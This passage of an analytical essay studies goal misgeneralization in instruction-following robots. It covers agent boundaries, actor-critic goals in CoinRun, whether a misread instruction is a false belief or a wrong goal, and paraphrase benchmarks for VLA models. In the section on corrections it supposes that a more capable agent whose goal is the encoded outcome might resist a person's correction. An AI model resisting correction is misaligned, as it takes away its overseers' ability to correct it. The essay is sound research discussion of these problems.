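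The kitchen robot has a similar structure, with the encoder as the step that merges situations. Suppose the aim throughout is to do what the person wants. The best policy for the encoder and controller together gets all 100 instructions right, because the sentences contain the necessary information. The robot gets 72, which is 28 short of optimal. The controller alone can do no better than choose the outcome the person most often wants when it receives a given code. As long as every code is right more often than wrong, its maximum is 80, so the robot falls only 8 short. Those 8 are the fumbles that followed a correct reading. The 18 neat deliveries to the wrong place don't count against the controller, because they were the best response to the codes it received.

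Jiang points out that the expected reward of a fixed policy is the same wherever the agent's boundary is drawn, because measuring it only requires running the policy many times and averaging the results. The robot fulfils 72 instructions in 100 and sends 18 objects to the wrong place under every boundary. Two engineers who draw the boundary differently can therefore agree completely about what the robot will do, but disagree about how much of the shortfall is the agent's own error.

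### An experiment for finding agents

Jiang treats the boundary as a subjective choice. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment that could help to locate it. Roughly, the paper counts a system as an agent if it would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. A firm would change its prices if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper raises the rock as a problem for the method of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does and so could mistake the rock for an agent.

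Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse goes right, which gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four. Once it has had time to learn this, it will choose left, because slipping will usually carry it to the right. Its choice counts as a decision because its policy adapts to a change in what its actions do.

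A further test separates goals from means. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, changes in the ice stop affecting the mouse's policy, so its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

An installed thermostat fails the test for agency. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that in reinforcement learning, a trained policy with fixed parameters is generally not an agent, but the system that includes its training process is.

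Under a strict reading of this criterion, only the widest of the four boundaries contains an agent. If someone swapped the effects of two motor commands on the day of the 100 instructions, the robot's policy would stay the same and the arm would go the wrong way. "Generally" is an important qualification, though, because a robot that kept a record of its attempts might adjust without any change to its parameters.

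The test is more useful for sorting the robot's parts. If the robot were trained twice, for two kitchens where cups belong in different places, a frozen encoder would come out the same both times, so it behaves like part of the surroundings. The controller would come out different, and so would an encoder trained along with it. The resulting boundary is nearly the same as one drawn around the parts that training changed, but the test better handles an encoder that training could have changed but hardly did. That encoder still counts as part of the agent if other demonstrations would have changed it.

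The procedure assigns decisions that serve the same objective to the same agent, so it groups the encoder and controller into one agent when they share a training objective. Kenton and colleagues list this as a fault because the procedure also merges a person and a robot assistant that share an objective. But merging seems right for two halves of a network that never operate apart.

The experiment still requires someone to choose which variables to include, and that choice can change what counts as a decision. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's reading is correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller instead leaves out whether the reading is correct,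 the blueprint's goal is to produce a certain kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues conclude that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes, and Abel and colleagues rely on this result for their own argument.

The other limit matters for misgeneralization because the proof that the procedure finds the right agents assumes that every agent acts optimally after every change. A robot that misgeneralizes acts well in situations its training covered and badly elsewhere. The experiment can therefore show what the robot was trained to pursue, but not necessarily what the trained robot pursues in an unfamiliar kitchen.

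### The actor and the critic

A mistake about the boundary can also hide a risk. Many reinforcement learning systems train two components together: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward they will bring. Kenton and colleagues analyse a one-step version. The critic outputs Q, a list with one score for each possible action. The actor picks an action, A, which changes the state of the world, S, and the state determines the reward, R. The actor's objective is the score of its chosen action, Q(A). The critic's objective is −(R − Q(A))², which is highest when the score matches the reward.

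Suppose a safety researcher draws this system with the critic as the only agent. To find out what an agent has an incentive to control, researchers usually look for variables on a path from its decision to its objective. In this diagram, neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's scores to its objective, so the researcher would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues call that conclusion incorrect, because in any practical sense the actor and critic together are trying to influence the state and the reward.

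Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies two agents, the actor and the critic. If the effects of actions on the world change, the critic scores those actions differently even when everything else stays fixed. The actor chooses differently only if the critic's scores change, so it responds to the world entirely through the critic. This two-agent diagram is accurate, but the usual analysis of incentives handles only one agent. Kenton and colleagues say that a version of that analysis for several agents would need to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic.

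They also draw a coarser diagram of the same system that leaves out the critic's scores and has a single agent, whose action affects the state and through it the reward. This diagram again shows the incentive to influence the state and the reward.

The kitchen robot could mislead a safety researcher in the same way. A diagram of the controller alone shows a part that matches outcomes to codes, and a diagram of the encoder alone shows a part that matches codes to sentences. Only a diagram of both shows that the system carries cups to the bin when people want them in the sink. A researcher who draws a narrow boundary can therefore locate a fault correctly and still fail to see what the whole system will do to the world.

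*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an actor and a critic that learned different goals. Langosco and colleagues examined their CoinRun agent, which runs to the end of the level and ignores the coin when it is elsewhere. They measured the critic's scores for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The scores were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall at the end of the level instead of the coin.

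The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor pursued whatever the critic scored highest, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it after passing through. Instead, it kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases. In a typical run, the critic's score peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going. The actor's proxy goal was to move right, the critic's was to reach the wall, and neither was to get the coin.

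The system's learned goal depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. Once training is over, only the actor chooses moves, so if the boundary encloses only the part that plays the game, the goal is "move right". If the boundary also encloses the training process, it includes the critic, and the system then contains two wrong goals that conflict at the wall. The definition that Langosco and colleagues use offers little help in combining these goals, since they acknowledge that it doesn't naturally fit systems made of several agents.

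The experiment also complicates the model that Kenton and colleagues use, in which the actor aims for high scores from the critic. That assumption could appear true throughout training, when moving right and reaching the wall required the same behaviour, and then fail once the agent could pass through the wall. Langosco and colleagues point out that this kind of mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the correct values. Similarly, an engineer who found that a robot's goal encoder produced every code correctly still wouldn't know whether the controller follows those codes in a new kitchen. In the 100-instruction example, the controller is assumed to follow them, so all 18 unwanted outcomes trace back to the encoder.

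### Is agency then a matter of perspective?

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object to the view that agency depends on a frame. If it did, they argue, agency would be a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. If they are right, whether the kitchen robot is one agent should be a fact that doesn't change when an engineer redraws a diagram.

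Kagan and colleagues propose to look at how a system processes information. Class I systems react to inputs and have no memory. Class II systems have an internal state but follow fixed rules. In Class III systems, the rules change as a result of the system's own activity. They consider being in Class III necessary for agency, but not sufficient.

This criterion seems to need a boundary as well. An encoder and controller with fixed parameters follow fixed rules, which puts them in Class I or II. If the system includes the training process, the same network is part of a Class III system, because Kagan and colleagues assign a system to the highest class it contains. They also note that boundaries between a system and its environment can be fuzzy, especially when one information-processing system operates inside another, as the encoder does here. Which class a system belongs to is an objective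 question, but only after someone has specified the system.

A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and anyone can measure both. Under the view that Abel and colleagues defend, verdicts are also facts relative to a frame, so the objection probably proves less than it appears to. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) gives a similar reply for its own theory of agents, which depends on choices such as what counts as outside the system and how long a period to study. It treats these choices as part of specifying what is being described, and holds that comparisons are valid only when the choices match. By that rule, it would be a mistake to call one robot safer than another because it has 0 wrong goals rather than 18 if the first count leaves out the encoder and the second includes it.

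Another way to keep agents real is to make their reality depend on a perspective inside the agent rather than an external one, as Winning (2019) does in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*. This may work well for people, who have a view about where they end and the world begins. It helps less with the robot, since nothing in a fixed encoder and controller obviously has such a view.

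The comparison with speed is incomplete because no frame is better than another for measuring speed, whereas some ways of dividing up a robot are plainly silly, such as drawing a boundary around the encoder and one finger of the gripper. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose frames by how well they help predict or explain behavior. They take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it makes sense to ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does.

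In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a number. To score a system against a proposed goal, they consider policies that pursue the goal with varying degrees of success and are otherwise as random as possible. They find the policy that best predicts the system's choices, and the score is how much better it predicts them than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse choosing between two directions scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69, the maximum, if it always does.

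The same calculation works for the 100 instructions, with some simplification. Suppose the robot can leave an object in any of ten places, a fumble counts as leaving it in a wrong one, and the place is the robot's choice. If a proposed goal correctly predicts the place with frequency q, its score is

log 10 + q log q + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/9)

using natural logarithms. "Do what the person asked" is right 72% of the time and scores 1.09. "Bring about the encoded goal" is right 90% of the time and scores 1.76, out of a possible 2.30.

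This advantage comes from information about the encoder, not from drawing the boundary around the controller. Someone who had never looked inside the robot, but had learned from experience which sentences it misreads and how, could also predict its behaviour correctly 90% of the time from the sentences alone. Their predictions would be the same whether they described the whole robot as one agent with predictable wrong goals or as a good controller with a predictably faulty encoder.

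Prediction does rule out some descriptions. MacDermott and colleagues note that when an agent takes instructions, its goal-directedness is fully apparent only if the proposed goal can refer to the instruction. If people ask for each of the ten places equally often and the robot uses each equally often, any preference for particular places predicts its behaviour no better than chance, so "it wants things in the bin" scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the score depends heavily on which variables the observer includes. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the proposed goal can be to do whatever the policy does.

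Predictive power can rule out poor frames, but it doesn't determine whether to treat the controller or the whole robot as the agent. That choice depends more on what the observer can see and change. A person in the kitchen gives the robot a sentence and sees the outcome, so the whole robot is the natural unit for them. An engineer who can read the codes and replace the encoder has good reason to judge the parts separately.

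## Is a misread instruction a false belief or a wrong goal?

A waiter who brings tea to someone who ordered coffee probably wanted to bring what the customer ordered, but had a false belief about what that was. People often explain each other's mistakes this way, and the same explanation works for the kitchen robot if we treat its encoder and controller as one agent with a standing goal of doing what people ask. When someone said "sink", this agent believed they had asked for the bin and acted sensibly on that belief, so the mistake belongs to the whole agent even though its goal was right.

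The alternative is an agent whose goal is the encoded outcome itself. Once the encoder returns the code for the bin, this agent's goal is a cup in the bin, and the person's words have no further role. The agent has no belief about the request that could be false. The difference matters because telling someone the facts usually corrects a false belief, but someone with the wrong goal may already know the facts.

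Counting successful predictions doesn't distinguish a false belief from a wrong goal. Over many requests, the goal "do whatever the encoder returns" predicts the robot's movements better than "do what the person asked", but only if the comparison leaves out beliefs. A robot that has the goal "do what the person asked" and believes that people ask for whatever the encoder returns would be predicted to make the same movements, for every sentence, as a robot with the first goal.

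### The shopper and the detective

Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) gives the standard illustration of how a goal differs from a record of the facts. A man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys (the passage is quoted in full in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*). The two lists could be identical. But if the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, not in his list. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. The detective corrects a mismatch by changing the list, and the shopper corrects it by changing what is in the basket, as Thompson (1998) describes it in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on the book.

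Philosophers now call this difference *direction of fit*. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so a mismatch is a fault in the belief, whereas the world is supposed to change to fit a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Anscombe says nothing about beliefs or desires in this passage, and that people began to read it that way after a 1975 paper by John Searle. Her point was that a person can know what happens either by believing something already true or by intentionally doing it.

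The goal code seems to have the same role as the shopper's list. If the code stands for a cup in the bin and the arm drops the cup on the floor, the mistake is in the performance, and nobody would fix it by changing the code to "cup on the floor". But a shopper's list can also be wrong before the shopping starts. Suppose the man's wife dictates "butter", and he writes "margarine" and buys margarine. He shopped correctly, because the basket matches the list. But the list also has to match what she said, and as a record of her words it is as faulty as a careless detective's.

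### A code that both describes and directs

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, describes representations that both say how things are and direct what to do, and names them after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her definition depends on the idea of a proper function. A thing's proper function is, roughly, what earlier things of its type did that explains why more of them keep being produced. They don't have to succeed often. An eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye.

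A representation is *directive* if its proper function is to guide its users to bring about what it represents, as a blueprint guides a builder. It is *descriptive* if users guided by it can do their own jobs in the normal way only when what it represents is true. For example, the belief that an umbrella is in the hall closet helps its owner stay dry only if the umbrella is there.

Millikan's simplest example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call is directive because it brings her chicks to the food, roughly telling them "come here and eat". It is also descriptive, with the rough content "there is food here", because it does the chicks good only if there is food where she calls. Millikan thinks it unlikely that a chick forms a belief about food, consults a desire to eat, and then works out what to do. The call leads directly to the action. She therefore considers such representations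 more primitive than beliefs or desires, and not simply a belief and a desire joined together.

Millikan wrote about animals, people and language, but her definition seems to extend naturally to a robot's goal code if training does for the code what natural selection did for the hen's call. Training kept the connection between certain sentences and the bin code because, when the encoder returned that code, the controller put things in the bin, which matched the demonstrations. The code is directive because it guides the controller to put the cup in the bin. It is also descriptive because that guidance serves its purpose only if the person asked for the bin. The case is less clear with a frozen encoder, because text alone shaped its codes, and the arm learned to use them later. But the controller still learned to use them as a guide to what people had asked for.

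If the goal code is a representation of this kind, then when the robot misreads "sink", the code is false as a description of the request but succeeds as a directive, because the cup goes into the bin. The person objects to the false description, which is some support for calling the event a misunderstanding.

The support is limited because a false description is not yet a false belief. According to Millikan, an animal can use a purely descriptive representation only if it can combine it with a goal and infer what to do. The simple kitchen robot makes no such inference, because it has no separate record that someone asked for the bin and no stored desire to do what people ask. Millikan's account of strict orders fits the robot better. She suggests that "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" gives the listener an intention directly, without a desire or a decision in between. The robot's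 instruction works in much the same way, so describing the robot as having a standing goal and a false belief attributes two states to it when it has only one.

Some philosophers object that Millikan's wider theory would make every representation double in this way. If they are right, the label still applies to the goal code but can't explain what is unusual about it.

Animals can come closer to having a separate belief. Millikan's examples also include the honeybee dance, which both shows other bees where nectar is and sends them there. But she mentions a finding that a bee isn't moved by a dance pointing to a place where that bee has previously found a large body of water. So what a bee has learned can override the signal. A comparable robot would have information about what people are likely to want, and would hesitate over a code that conflicted with it. A robot whose controller obeys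 every code doesn't treat any code as a claim that might be false.

### Three thermostats

A thermostat shows how the same behaviour can be explained by a false belief or a different goal. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, but its sensor reads 3 degrees too high. The heater switches off when the sensor reads 20, so the thermostat holds the room at 17, just as a working thermostat set to 17 would. We could describe the faulty thermostat as wanting 20 degrees and falsely believing the room has reached it, and the working one as wanting 17 and being right about the temperature.

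The heater runs whenever the sensor's reading, T + e, is below the setting s, where T is the true temperature and e is the sensor's error. This is the same as T < s − e. Only the difference between s and e affects the heater, so a setting of 25 with a sensor that reads 8 degrees too high would also hold the room at 17. Someone who watched the heater in every kind of weather could learn that s − e is 17, but not the value of s or e.

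Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, treat a thermostat as a borderline case for ascribing beliefs or goals, because "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. The ambiguity between a false belief and a wrong goal doesn't depend on that vocabulary, since an engineer who talks only about settings and sensor errors faces it too.

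A misread instruction is like a thermostat dial that has slipped on its shaft, so that it points to 20 when the mechanism inside is set to 17. The thermostat's sensor still works.

| Thermostat | Dial | Internal setting | Sensor error | Room settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 17 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Faulty sensor | 20 | 20 | +3 | 17 |
| Slipped dial | 20 | 17 | 0 | 17 |

Replacing the sensor brings the room to 20 degrees if the sensor was faulty and makes no difference to the other two thermostats. So inspecting the parts can distinguish a mistake about the room's temperature from a low target. It helps less with the slipped dial, because that thermostat has a single internal setting, which is both its only record of what the owner asked for and the temperature it maintains. "It believes the owner wants 17" and "it wants 17" therefore describe the same setting.

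The kitchen robot is like the thermostat with the slipped dial. Its cameras show the kitchen correctly, and the error arises between the person's request and the robot's internal target. An engineer who found the bin code inside the robot would know where the fault was, but could still describe it as either a false belief or a wrong goal.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) models an agent's goal and its beliefs about its environment as a single object. An observer may attribute such an object to an agent if the agent's behaviour would be the best way to achieve the goal in the environment as the agent believes it to be. Every deterministic policy is the uniquely best one for at least one such object. There is always a trivial one, in which the agent believes that acting in any other way would make success impossible. There are usually many others, and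 they can be very different. McGregor and colleagues point out that we can infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour only if we know its beliefs, and vice versa.

They also acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank the permissible attributions, and they suspect that the trivial one would rarely be a useful explanation of a real agent. That leaves room to reject silly descriptions of the robot, and one obvious way is to prefer simple ones.

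### Why simplicity doesn't decide

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, investigated whether a preference for simplicity can recover what people want from what they do. In their model, a person has a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy:

π = p(R)

The planner p includes everything that affects how an agent acts on its goals, such as biases, limited foresight and false beliefs. An observer sees the policy π and tries to infer p and the reward function R.

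We can't infer an agent's goal from its behaviour without further assumptions. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. So any behaviour is compatible with any goal if we allow any planner.

Researchers usually avoid results like this by giving simpler explanations more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. Any pair that produces π contains enough information to compute π, since one only has to apply p to R. No pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself. But a short program can turn π into each of these absurd pairs, so they are all close to that minimum:

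- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

An even more awkward alternative reverses the signs of both the planner p and the reward R in a sensible pair, so that the new planner treats a reward the way the old one would treat its negative. The policy stays the same, and the description is hardly any longer. Measured by description length, a robot that wants to obey and sometimes misreads a sentence is about as simple as a robot that wants to disobey but is so bad at it that it usually obeys.

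The result assumes that the observer already knows the complete policy and how the environment works, so watching for longer can't help. It also assumes that policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state, although a state can include the whole history. Finally, it assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Without this assumption, someone could invent a language that gives the sensible pair the shortest description.

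The proof shows that the absurd pairs are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex. They argue that human irrationality is very detailed. For example, an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is weaker for the kitchen robot, whose one bias might be easy to describe.

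Simplicity still doesn't seem to settle whether the robot had a false belief or a wrong goal. In one description, the robot has the goal "do what the person asked" and a belief supplied by the encoder. In the other, its goal is "do whatever the encoder returns". Both descriptions contain the whole encoder and the whole controller, so their lengths differ by perhaps a sentence, and changing the programming language could easily change which one is shorter.

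Engineers know more about a robot than its behaviour, and the theorem doesn't cover that extra knowledge. They can trace which parts respond to the sentence and which to the camera, and they know what training rewarded. This is enough to rule out the explanation that the robot wants to disobey, since no part of it functions as such a desire. But as with the slipped dial, someone can know how every part works and still have to decide whether to call one of them a belief or a goal.

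People manage to judge each other's goals despite all this, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are usually reasonable assumptions about what an animal wants, so its behaviour can reveal what it believes. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are often uncertain, so the paper calls attribution "very underdetermined".

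Knowing that a robot's builders meant it to follow instructions doesn't make its misreadings easier to classify. Someone who assumes that following instructions is its goal has already ruled out a wrong goal, so they will classify every competent misreading as a false belief, whatever the robot does.

### The instruction as evidence

Some designs build that assumption in. In an *assistance game*, a human and an AI assistant both try to maximise the same reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The assistant's goal is always whatever the human wants. An instruction is evidence about that goal rather than a new goal, just as seeing someone reach for a towel is evidence that they want to dry something.

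Write g for what the person wants and x for what they say. The assistant updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(g | x) ∝ P(x | g) × P(g)

P(g) is how likely people are to want outcome g in general, and P(x | g) is how likely someone who wants g is to use the words x. A misreading is then an error of inference. The assistant was wrong about how people talk or what they tend to want, or it confused one sentence with another. None of these errors affects its goal. If an agent really works this way, then when it misreads an instruction, it literally has the right goal and a false belief.

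This view also covers mistakes in the instruction itself. Suppose a person wants the cup in the sink but says "bin" by mistake. A robot that does what the person asked would take the cup to the bin, but an assistant could put it in the sink if it had enough evidence that people don't throw away good cups.

A faulty encoder need not give an assistant false beliefs. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) proves a related result about the human player. In this version of the game, the human can't see everything, and the assistant may obstruct their view. A human who knows the rules and the assistant's fixed policy can still form calibrated beliefs about the world, meaning beliefs whose probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Obstruction leaves the human less certain but not miscalibrated, so the paper calls it "interference" rather than "deception".

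The same reasoning should apply to an assistant that reads instructions through an encoder with known faults. Suppose 60% of requests about cups are for the sink and 40% are for the bin. The encoder returns the bin code for every bin request, but also for a quarter of the sink requests. Out of 100 requests, the assistant receives the bin code 55 times, and in 15 of those the person asked for the sink. If the assistant knows these figures, the bin code doesn't mislead it, because it still gives the sink a probability of 15/55, or about 27%. If taking a cup to the wrong place is ten times as bad as bothering someone with a question, the assistant should ask, because the expected harm of going ahead is 2.7 times the harm of asking.

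A robot that takes every bin code at face value assigns no probability to the sink. Its false belief comes from trusting the encoder too much. If it had allowed for the encoder's errors, it would only have been uncertain. An agent whose goal is the encoded outcome would never ask what was meant, because it has no uncertainty about that goal. If a robot asks questions at sensible moments, that is therefore some evidence that it has a belief about the request, although a designer could also program a robot to ask whenever two codes are close together.

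Most robots that misread instructions are not built as assistance games. In imitation learning, nobody specifies a fixed human goal for the robot to learn about. One can still describe such a robot as if it were making inferences, but that description is open to the same doubts as any other pair of beliefs and goals. The theorem about planners also applies to the assistant. To estimate P(x | g), the assistant needs a model of how people get from what they want to what they say, and it cannot learn that model from observing people, however much it observes them, without some further assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the assistant can keep misreading people even though its goal is right.

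### Telling the robot that it misread

Correcting someone is the obvious way to find out whether they made a mistake or wanted something else. A waiter who brings tea and hears "I ordered coffee" will usually take the tea back. The person can test the robot the same way by saying "No, I said the sink" while the arm is moving toward the bin. If the robot was trying to do what the person asked, it has just learned that it was wrong and should take the cup to the sink. If its goal was to get the cup into the bin, the correction gives it no reason to stop, and a more capable agent with that goal might resist.

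Röder and Eppe (2022), in *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections*, trained agents to respond to such corrections. A simulated robot faces two or three objects on a table and receives an instruction such as "reach the cuboid". When it interacts with the wrong object, a program acting as the instructor adds a correction to the end of the instruction, such as "sorry, the blue cuboid" or "sorry, not the red one". The robot then continues with the longer text as its goal. It receives a reward of −1 at every step until it achieves the current goal.

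The corrections were meant to handle several kinds of misunderstanding. An instruction might be ambiguous because there are two cuboids, the robot might mistake an apple for a tomato, or the instructor might name the wrong object. Half of the training episodes included a correction.

The agents learned to follow corrections in reaching and pushing tasks. Corrections phrased as negations were slightly harder to learn than ones that named the right object. When pushing with three objects on the table, the agents took millions of steps to exceed the success rate an agent could get from the uncorrected episodes alone. Röder and Eppe left out tasks that were too hard for their learning method, so the results show that this kind of training can work, but not that it works generally.

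Training rewarded these agents for obeying corrections, so their obedience doesn't show that they wanted to do the right thing all along and had simply misunderstood. To the agent, a correction is more text in the same input, and it learned which movements earn reward after that text just as it did for the original instruction. An agent with the goal "reach whatever object the latest words pick out" would pass every trial, and so would an agent that wants to do what the instructor wants and revises its belief about what that is.

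With only two objects, an agent doesn't need to understand the correction. Röder and Eppe acknowledge that the task is then "basically switching to the other object". The instructor also spoke up only when the agent was wrong, so switching after every correction would always have worked. One could test for this by saying "not the red one" while the robot is already reaching for the green one. A robot that understands the words will keep reaching for the green object, and one that has only learned to switch will go to the red one. This would show whether the agent understands corrections, but not whether it has beliefs about what the instructor wants.

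The test has the same weakness in the kitchen. The goal encoder processes "No, I said the sink" like any other sentence. If it now returns the sink code, the arm turns around, whether we describe the robot as having corrected a false belief or as having received a new goal. Obedience counts only against the hypothesis that the robot had a lasting goal of putting cups in the bin. Disobedience is just as hard to interpret, because an encoder that misread "sink" in the first sentence may well misread it again in the correction. The robot will then carry on to the bin even if it has no lasting goal of putting cups there.

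A more informative test would use evidence the robot was never rewarded for acting on during training. Someone could show it a written copy of the original request, or mention that the cup is their favourite, without telling it to do anything. If the robot changed course, it would be using a fact about the request or the person to reconsider what to do, which is how a belief about someone's wishes should work. If it didn't, it might just be unable to understand notes or hints. The test would also be weaker for an agent built on a language model, because the model's training text contains many examples of people responding to notes, hints and complaints. The agent could have learned that pattern without having any settled aim of doing what its user wants.

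The robot's later behavior may reveal more than its response to the correction. A waiter who learns that he misheard "coffee" as "tea" will probably listen more carefully to the next order, because he has learned something about his hearing as well as about one customer. A robot with some memory and a belief about what people ask for could do the same. After being corrected about a cup, it might check before taking a spoon to the bin. If the encoder and controller have fixed parameters and keep no record of earlier requests, the robot can't learn from the correction in this way. It will turn around when someone corrects it, but it will take the next cup to the bin as readily as the first.

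## How often do instruction-following robots competently do the wrong task?

In the 100-instruction example, the robot did what people wanted 72 times, delivered 18 objects neatly to the wrong place and fumbled 10. Most robot benchmarks would report only the 72 successes, so a robot that fumbled the other 28 would get the same score. At the end of each episode, a program checks whether the requested task is complete, and a cup wrongly put in the bin and a cup dropped on the floor both fail that check.

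To tell these robots apart, researchers have to check each episode against the other tasks that were possible in the scene. Every episode then has one of three outcomes:

- *intended task done*: the robot completes what the person wanted;
- *another task done*: the robot completes a different task that was possible in the scene;
- *no task done*: the robot stalls, drops the object or completes nothing recognisable.

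Evaluators have to choose which other tasks to check. If the list is too short, a robot that carries the cup to a shelf counts as having done nothing. But a robot that drops the cup counts as completing "put the cup on the floor" if the list is too long. A reasonable list would contain the tasks the robot was trained on and any others that people would plausibly request in that scene.

Automatic scorers can also confuse the right task with a similar one. *CriticHack* (2026) sorts robots' attempts to open the middle drawer of a cabinet into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. Robometer, a model that estimates from images whether a robot has succeeded, gave an average score of 0.68 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 0.62 to those that opened the wrong one. If we pick one attempt of each type at random, the correct one scores higher only 58% of the time, compared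 with 50% by chance.

### Rewording the instruction

Much of the evidence comes from variations on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that researchers routinely use to test VLAs. Its four main suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, point out that developers usually fine-tune a policy on one fixed sentence per task and then test it on the same sentences. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how the robot would handle a new wording.

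*LIBERO-PRO* varies the objects, their starting positions, the instruction, the task and the surroundings, and tests three models with 50 episodes per task. Its evidence on rewording is hard to use because the introduction reports severe sensitivity to even minimal rewording, but the results section describes the models as apparently stable and attributes this to overfitting. Among later papers, Li and colleagues say it reports a collapse under minimal rewording, while Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, say it found accuracy intact.

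Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change, including new camera angles, new lighting and rewritten instructions. Rewriting the instructions lowered scores by 14.0 to 49.7 percentage points. The original OpenVLA had the largest drop, from 76.5% to 26.8%, and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version trained on all four suites, had the smallest, from 97.6% to 83.6%. The average drop was 25.3 points, the second smallest among the seven kinds of change. Fei and colleagues suspected that it was relatively small because the models were barely using language, not because they understood it well.

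*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by using only the Goal suite, where all ten tasks start from the same scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. Its 4,092 paraphrases change how the instruction describes the action, how it names the object, or both. Success rates for seven model configurations fell by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points, with π0.5 dropping from 97.6% to 71.4%. Success was 19.8 to 51.0 points lower when a paraphrase renamed the object, such as by calling the stove a "range", than when it kept the original name. Average success was about 48% when the paraphrase was a hint such as "The stove is still off". The more recent *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports success rates from 51.16% to 82.24% on the same paraphrases.

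A robot can also fail a rewording test because the rewording changed the task and the robot followed it correctly. One researcher on the Li team reviewed 240 machine-written paraphrases and judged that 78 of them changed the task. On the Goal suite, the original OpenVLA lost 55.8 points on the sentences that changed the task and 31.8 points on the others. Some of the larger loss may therefore come from robots that followed the new sentence while the program checked for the old task. Kim and colleagues' paraphrases are less likely to have this problem. They had 15 people review a sample of 205, and a majority judged that 204 of them called for the same behaviour as the original.

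Even with perfect paraphrases, we can't tell from a lower success rate what the robot did instead. A 26-point drop for π0.5 means 26 more failures in every 100 episodes, and the robot could have completed a different task in all of them or in none.

### What was the robot trying to do?

For each task, Kim and colleagues averaged the paths the robot's gripper took in successful episodes. They measured how far each failed path was from that average, using a method that allows for differences in speed. They called a failure "execution-level" if its path was no further from the average than the most distant successful path, and "planning-level" if it was further. They interpret planning-level failures as failures to identify the task. Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures were planning-level, depending on the model.

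The measure doesn't support that interpretation very well, because it compares each failure only with the path for the intended task. A robot that neatly puts the wine bottle on the rack instead of turning on the stove and a robot that just waves its arm about are both far from that path. A robot could also set off correctly, miss its grip and then wander until time runs out. That is an execution failure, but the measure might classify it as planning-level because of the wandering.

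Kim and colleagues also checked whether their result depended on their choice of cutoff, but they only tried stricter cutoffs, which can only move failures from execution-level to planning-level. Planning-level failures therefore remain the majority under a stricter rule, but the original rule may still have counted too many failures as planning-level.

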